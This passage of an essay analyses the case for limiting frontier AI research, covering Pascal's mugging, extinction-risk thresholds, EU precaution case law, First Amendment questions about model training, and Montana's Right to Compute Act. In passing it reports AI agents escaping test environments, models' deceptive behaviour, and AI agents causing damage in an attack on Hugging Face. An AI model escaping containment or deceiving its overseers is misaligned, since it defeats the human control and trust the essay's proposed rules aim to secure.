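A method that does count the full size of a catastrophe has the opposite weakness, because a large enough outcome can decide the matter even when it is very unlikely. In a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging and Bostrom developed, a mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But the mugger can raise the promised reward until its expected value exceeds that of the wallet, so a strict believer in expected value has to hand over the wallet.

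Critics of AI safety rules often accuse supporters of the rules of falling for Pascal's mugging. Broughel's *Rules for Robots*, a report from an American free-market think tank, recommends avoiding it when regulating AI. The charge is fair if the argument for a rule rests only on multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical number.

Philosophers have not agreed on how small a probability must be before people may ignore it. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion for his own decisions. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable.

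Most estimates of the risk from AI are well above all three thresholds. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 260, and the median of 5% in the survey of researchers is 1 in 20. Ball's 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, is exactly at Buffon's threshold. The college graduates' answer of 1 in 30 million is below it, and anyone who agrees with them has good reason to suspect a Pascal's mugging.

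The chance that a particular limit prevents a catastrophe is smaller than the chance of the catastrophe. A short delay at one company might have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, even if the total risk of extinction is 5%. The low probability alone doesn't make the delay unreasonable. A seat belt is very unlikely to save anyone's life on a given trip, but people still wear one because it takes almost no effort.

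A better test is whether the limit would be worthwhile if only the 8 billion people alive today counted. A year's delay that led to 6 million deaths but lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would pass, because the lower risk would save 8 million lives on average. If the same delay lowered the chance by only one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average, and would look worthwhile only if a vast number of future people were also counted.

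### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Giving even modest weight to that loss strengthens the case for limits. Jones's recommended spending rises from 15.8% of output to 29.5% if people also value one future generation the same size as the present one. In the expected-value example, counting another 8 billion people lowers the break-even figure from 0.075 to about 0.038 percentage points.

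Some longtermist philosophers would also count people who could live in the future. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that the Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million times the present population. If all of them count equally, a year's delay that loses 6 million lives would save as many in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 1.7 billion.

That calculation leaves out the other ways humanity could die out during the delay. Ord's estimates for existential catastrophes over the next century are about 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war, or roughly 0.03% a year in total. If a safe superintelligence would end those dangers, each year of waiting has to lower the risk from AI by more than about 0.03 percentage points to be worthwhile. This threshold is much higher than 1 in 1.7 billion, but lower than the 0.075 points in the example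 that counts only people alive today.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two dangers against each other. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent from AI. Concern for future generations therefore doesn't justify waiting forever, and a ban that became permanent might also deprive them of most of the benefits superintelligence could bring.

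Counting future lives equally with present ones makes the losses of people alive today almost irrelevant. For someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives this way, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay stays at about 0.03 percentage points, whether the delay leads to 6 million deaths or 60 million. Shulman and Thornley say this kind of reasoning goes too far, because it would let a government impose extreme sacrifices on living people for a minuscule reduction in risk, which voters would not accept. Other philosophers answer that many moral traditions would regard ending humanity as an especially grave wrong, and that a generation could reasonably make great sacrifices to avoid it.

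Shulman and Thornley propose that governments decide by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the interests of people alive now. They think this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on the value of the far future. Governments could also fund measures that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, up to the amount that living people are willing to pay.

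## How would courts judge a strict limit on AI research?

A company that thought a limit on its research was excessive could challenge it in court. No court has yet ruled on such a limit, and the result would depend a good deal on where the company sued. European judges would apply the three-part proportionality test. American judges would first ask whether training a model counts as speech, because that determines how much the government has to prove.

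Judges may also have to decide whether to impose a limit themselves. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI to freeze frontier AI development, according to Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (2026).

### Precaution in the EU courts

The EU treaties base environmental policy on the precautionary principle, and EU judges have extended it to health and safety. Under the Commission's 2000 communication on the principle, officials must first identify a possible harm and evaluate the science as completely as they can. If they then act, they must review the measure as evidence comes in.

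The leading case, *Pfizer Animal Health*, concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. EU governments banned this use in 1998 because they feared that bacteria would become resistant to related antibiotics used to treat people. The EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, whose government had raised the concern. Pfizer, the only producer, sued and lost in 2002.

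The judges held that regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, but that they don't need conclusive proof if the available data adequately support their concern. Regulators may also reject their scientific committee's advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. On complex technical questions, judges intervene only if regulators have made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion.

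A rule requiring sealed test environments would easily meet this standard, since AI agents have already escaped from tests. A rule based on the risk of extinction would be harder to defend. Officials could cite surveys of experts, models' deceptive behaviour and the speed of progress. A company would reply that survey answers are opinions, whereas the governments in *Pfizer* had laboratory evidence of resistant bacteria. No EU court has decided whether expert forecasts are enough to show that a risk is more than conjecture.

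A few weeks after *Pfizer*, the same court decided *Artegodan*, in which drug companies challenged a Commission order to take certain appetite suppressants off the market. The court called precaution a general principle of EU law that requires authorities to put health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests. But it ruled for the companies because the Commission had no power to give the order. The judges added that the Commission had no new evidence about the drugs, only a new view of how to assess them. A higher court upheld the result in 2003, relying only on the Commission's lack of power. An AI regulator that wanted to withdraw a training licence might similarly have to show that something had changed since it granted the licence.

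Officials can also lose in court if they skip the cost-benefit analysis. In 2018 an EU court struck down most of the Commission's restrictions on fipronil, a pesticide that can harm bees, because the Commission had not examined the likely costs of acting and of doing nothing, even though its own communication on precaution calls for this.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that "scientific research shall be free of constraint". The Charter allows proportionate limits on this freedom if they have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. In 2020 the EU's highest court relied partly on academic freedom when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had driven the Central European University to move most of its teaching out of Budapest. The court has not decided whether an AI company's commercial research deserves as much protection as a university's.

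That question matters because EU judges defer less when a law seriously interferes with a fundamental right. In 2014 they struck down a law that made telephone and internet companies store everyone's communications records, although its aim of fighting serious crime was legitimate. A company challenging an AI law would want the judges to be that strict, and the government would want them to be as deferential as they were in *Pfizer*.

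A 2010 German case gives the government some support. The constitutional court upheld strict rules on genetically modified organisms, including some that burdened researchers, and held that legislators had a special duty of care while scientists did not yet know the long-term effects. But those rules regulated the research without forbidding it.

### Is training a model speech?

American courts have no general proportionality test. They apply one of three standards, depending on what kind of freedom a law restricts.

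| Standard | When judges use it | What the law needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Ordinary economic rules | A conceivable legitimate reason |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Rules that affect speech regardless of its content | A substantial link to an important public interest |
| Strict scrutiny | Rules aimed at the content of speech | A compelling public interest and narrow tailoring |

Courts would almost certainly uphold a limit on training AI models as an ordinary economic rule, unless training is speech. In that case, the First Amendment applies and the government would need much better evidence to justify the limit.

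The closest precedents are about encryption. In the 1990s anyone who wanted to publish encryption software online needed an export licence, because the US government treated the software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, reasoning that programmers use source code to share ideas and that the licensing officials had too much discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

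In 2000, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges must also consider what the code does. In 2001, a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted the program's function and not its message.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies these cases to the parts of an AI model. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them and discuss them with each other. Mark and Scher think judges would probably not extend this protection to a model's weights, because these are a huge set of numbers that instruct a machine and nobody uses them to communicate with other people.

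The model's outputs are harder to classify. The legal scholar Peter Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a chatbot can produce almost any text, so its output does not express what the developer wants to say, and that the chatbot has no rights of its own. The think tank TechFreedom disagrees. Defenders of protection can point out that listeners have rights too, since in 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though the foreigners who wrote it may have had no right to free speech themselves. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat text that a person produces with a model as that person's protected speech.

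A limit on training applies before the model has produced anything for anyone, so it looks less like censorship than a ban on publishing does. But a government can also restrict speech by restricting the tools people need for it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, an opinion piece, similarly argues that a cap on the size of AI models might restrict a great deal of expression, because artists and writers increasingly work with these models. Supporters of a cap would reply that it targets computation and affects art only incidentally.

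The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or AI output is speech. Two current cases may help to settle related questions, although neither involves a law that limits how large a model a company may train. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images. In September, a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may clarify how far governments can regulate AI. xAI is also fighting a California law that makes companies disclose what is in their training data (Law360, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

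### What the government would have to prove

A compute threshold applies regardless of what a model will say, so judges might well regard it as content-neutral and use intermediate scrutiny. Mark and Scher note that saving energy and making roads safer have counted as important interests under that standard, and preventing a catastrophe is surely at least as important. The government would not have to choose the mildest measure that works. However, the Supreme Court has required it to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", a demand much like the one EU judges made in *Pfizer*.

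Under American speech law, safety tests could trigger strict scrutiny, because a regulator that refuses a licence when a model produces instructions for a biological weapon is judging the content of the model's output. A plain cap on computing power avoids this problem, but it also stops harmless models. The law may therefore favour a broad rule over one that targets the danger more precisely.

Under strict scrutiny, a law must restrict no more speech than its purpose requires. This is close to the necessity step of the European proportionality test, but strict scrutiny has no separate balancing step afterwards. A law may fail if it covers many harmless models or leaves out models as dangerous as those it covers. Compute thresholds have both faults, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one safe.

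Mark and Scher are fairly hopeful that a strict limit would survive strict scrutiny because of a 2010 case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. The Supreme Court let the government bar an American group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to foreign terrorist organisations, without requiring proof that the lessons would lead to an attack. Mark and Scher think judges might treat AI help with biological weapons similarly, but could find loss of control too abstract.

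A case from the following year is less encouraging for the government. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because the studies the state cited linked the games to aggression but did not show that they caused it. *Holder* involved terrorism and foreign policy, where judges usually defer to the government, so the result for an AI law might depend on whether judges saw it as a matter of national security or consumer protection.

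If the First Amendment applies, a licence is also a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that such a scheme would need: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a rule that the government must justify any refusal. An "FDA for AI" conflicts with the last safeguard because it requires the company to prove that its product is safe. A content-neutral permit system, such as one for large gatherings in a park, does not need all these safeguards. An FDA-style licence would therefore be much more likely to survive a legal challenge if judges decided that training was not speech or that the licensing rules were content-neutral.

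Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous AI, and MIRI supervised the project. On its page for another version of the work (Mark 2025, in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*), MIRI calls the analysis a starting point because the subject is outside its team's expertise.

### Keeping research secret

A government could also forbid researchers to publish dangerous methods, as American law does with nuclear weapons. This would restrain speech more directly than requiring a licence for training, and judges presume that such restraints are unconstitutional.

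In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government could stop publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher expect a ban on publishing AI research to face this test.

The government did temporarily win one such case. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked it, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, and that free speech would be worthless to people killed in one. Six months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on the order.

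An AI regulator would have weaker evidence than the government had in 1979, when everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. AI agents have since done real damage in the attack on Hugging Face, but the damage was not irreparable, and the attack would not show that a particular paper was dangerous.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban some work on better algorithms, so American judges would have to decide whether the First Amendment protects doing research as well as publishing it. The Supreme Court has never answered that question. Mark and Scher think academic research would get strong protection and commercial research might get less.

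### Powers and fair procedure

An American limit could fail in court even if it restricted no speech. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear permission from Congress before it could make power companies shift away from coal. Agencies need the same permission for other decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to license frontier AI in general, so Congress would have to pass a law. The draft SAFE AI Act would help because it expressly mentions limits on the growth of capabilities.

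Since 2024, American judges have stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. They still give agencies some latitude on technical facts, but an agency must examine the evidence and explain its decision. For example, it would need good reasons for choosing 10²⁶ operations as a threshold and for keeping that number as algorithms improved.

Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for the White House to review a draft rule, usually 30 to 60 days for public comments, and up to 90 days for a final review. These steps can take as much as eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. Because AI could advance a great deal in that time, Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from these steps. But public comments let outsiders point out when a rule is needlessly harsh, so an agency that skipped them might write less proportionate rules.

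A company that already had a licence would normally be entitled to a hearing before losing it. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against Georgia for suspending uninsured drivers' licences after accidents without first considering whether the drivers were at fault. Officials can act before a hearing in an emergency, such as when they seize spoiled food. A company applying for its first licence has a weaker claim, and Mark and Scher suggest that licences should expire so that companies don't gain a permanent entitlement. They leave open whether the government would owe compensation to a company that had spent billions on a model it could no longer release.

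### Montana's right to compute

Outside Montana, judges would probably treat state AI laws as ordinary economic regulation and uphold them, according to *The Right to Compute*, an essay on the Appleseed AI blog. In April 2025, Montana's governor signed a law that makes restrictions much harder to defend (Center for Data Innovation, *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations*, 2025).

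Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on the lawful use of computers to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act covers hardware, software and algorithms, and counts a permit requirement as a restriction. An interest is compelling only if it is of the highest order and the government can't achieve it by less restrictive means.

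A Montana cap on training would probably fail this test. A company could show that audits or containment rules were less restrictive, and the state would have to demonstrate that they were not enough. The cap would also do little to prevent a catastrophe, because the company could train its model in Wyoming. The word "demonstrably" seems to require Montana to have the evidence before it acts, whereas EU regulators may act before the evidence is conclusive.

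Montana might argue that its cap made large training runs unlawful, so they no longer had a "lawful purpose". Judges would probably reject this argument, because it would let the state escape the Act by banning anything it liked. But the Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal it or make an exception. According to its text, the Act also expresses rights in Montana's constitution, which a legislature could not remove so easily. It is uncertain how far Montana's judges would accept this.

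The Act binds only state and local government and does not override federal law. A national compute cap would therefore apply in Montana as it would in any other state.

Other states have been slow to follow. New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment, and a separate bill was sent for further study in 2026 and did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*). In Ohio, a bill had passed its committee but not the full House by August 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 392*). The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* also lists bills in South Carolina and Virginia.

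In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault support such laws and regard licences based on computing power as an infringement. Like Ball, they want governments to regulate what people do with computers rather than the computers themselves. They also fear that a threshold meant for the largest companies would make it easier to regulate everyone else later. Their approach would do little to prevent an accident during training.

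### A human-rights duty to regulate

Companies would invoke their rights to challenge a limit, but some lawyers think human rights require one. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that the right to life obliges states to act against possible human extinction from AI. The main treaty on the right to life is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN committee that monitors it said in 2018 that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those that private companies create.

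European human-rights law contains similar duties. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip near Istanbul killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned of the danger. The European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible in 2004 for failing to act. In 2024 it ruled that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. That ruling relied on the right to private and family life and left Switzerland wide freedom to choose its methods.

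There are several objections to extending these duties to the risk of extinction from AI. States still disagree about whether the precautionary principle binds them outside particular treaties. The danger at the rubbish tip was well understood, while experts dispute whether superintelligence is possible. Human-rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, so it is unclear what the United States would owe to someone in Kenya whom a Californian company puts at risk.

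The right to life can also count against a limit, because patients may die waiting for treatments that AI would have helped discover. Another UN treaty recognises everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress and requires states to respect the freedom needed for research.

Enforcement is an even bigger problem. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it, and the United States ratified it on the condition that people can't rely on it directly in American courts. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right about the law, nobody could easily make either of the two leading AI powers obey the covenant.

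### A licence for large training runs

Suppose a new law requires a company to get a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. The company must show that it has sealed test environments and protects its weights well, and must submit the results of safety tests on its previous model. The regulator has 60 days to decide, and the company can appeal to a court.

If the EU passed this law, it would first have to show that it had the power to pass it. The EU has no general power to regulate dangerous research, so it would probably argue that a common licence prevents conflicting national rules from dividing the single market. The court has accepted this kind of argument for some product bans, but in 2000 it struck down a broad ban on tobacco advertising because the ban did too little to improve how the single market works. It is unclear whether the court would accept the argument for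 a licence that applied before there was any product.

The company would then say that notifying the Commission, as the AI Act already requires, is less burdensome. The EU could answer that a notice doesn't stop a company with poor containment from going ahead. A court following the deferential approach in *Pfizer* would probably accept that answer.

In the United States the results would vary with the standard that judges chose.

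| Law | Likely result for the licence | Main untested point |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | Upheld, if officials assess the costs and review the rule | Whether research freedom requires stricter review |
| US federal law, training is not speech | Upheld | Whether training is speech |
| US federal law, licence is content-neutral | Probably upheld | Whether forecasts can show a real harm |
| US federal law, licence depends on content | Uncertain | Whether AI catastrophe is a compelling enough concern |
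| Montana law, state licence | Probably struck down | How strictly judges read "demonstrably necessary" |
| International human-rights law | Allowed, but probably not required | Whether the right to life covers a disputed risk of extinction |

The American entries assume that Congress passed the law. If an agency created the licence under its existing powers, judges would probably strike it down without ruling on the free speech question.

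Replacing the licence with a fixed cap would make the law harder to defend in most of these courts. In the EU, officials would need to explain why even a well-protected company had to stop, and when they would review the decision. Mark and Scher warn that in the United States, if the First Amendment protects AI, an outright moratorium comes close to the kind of prior restraint that judges almost never allow.
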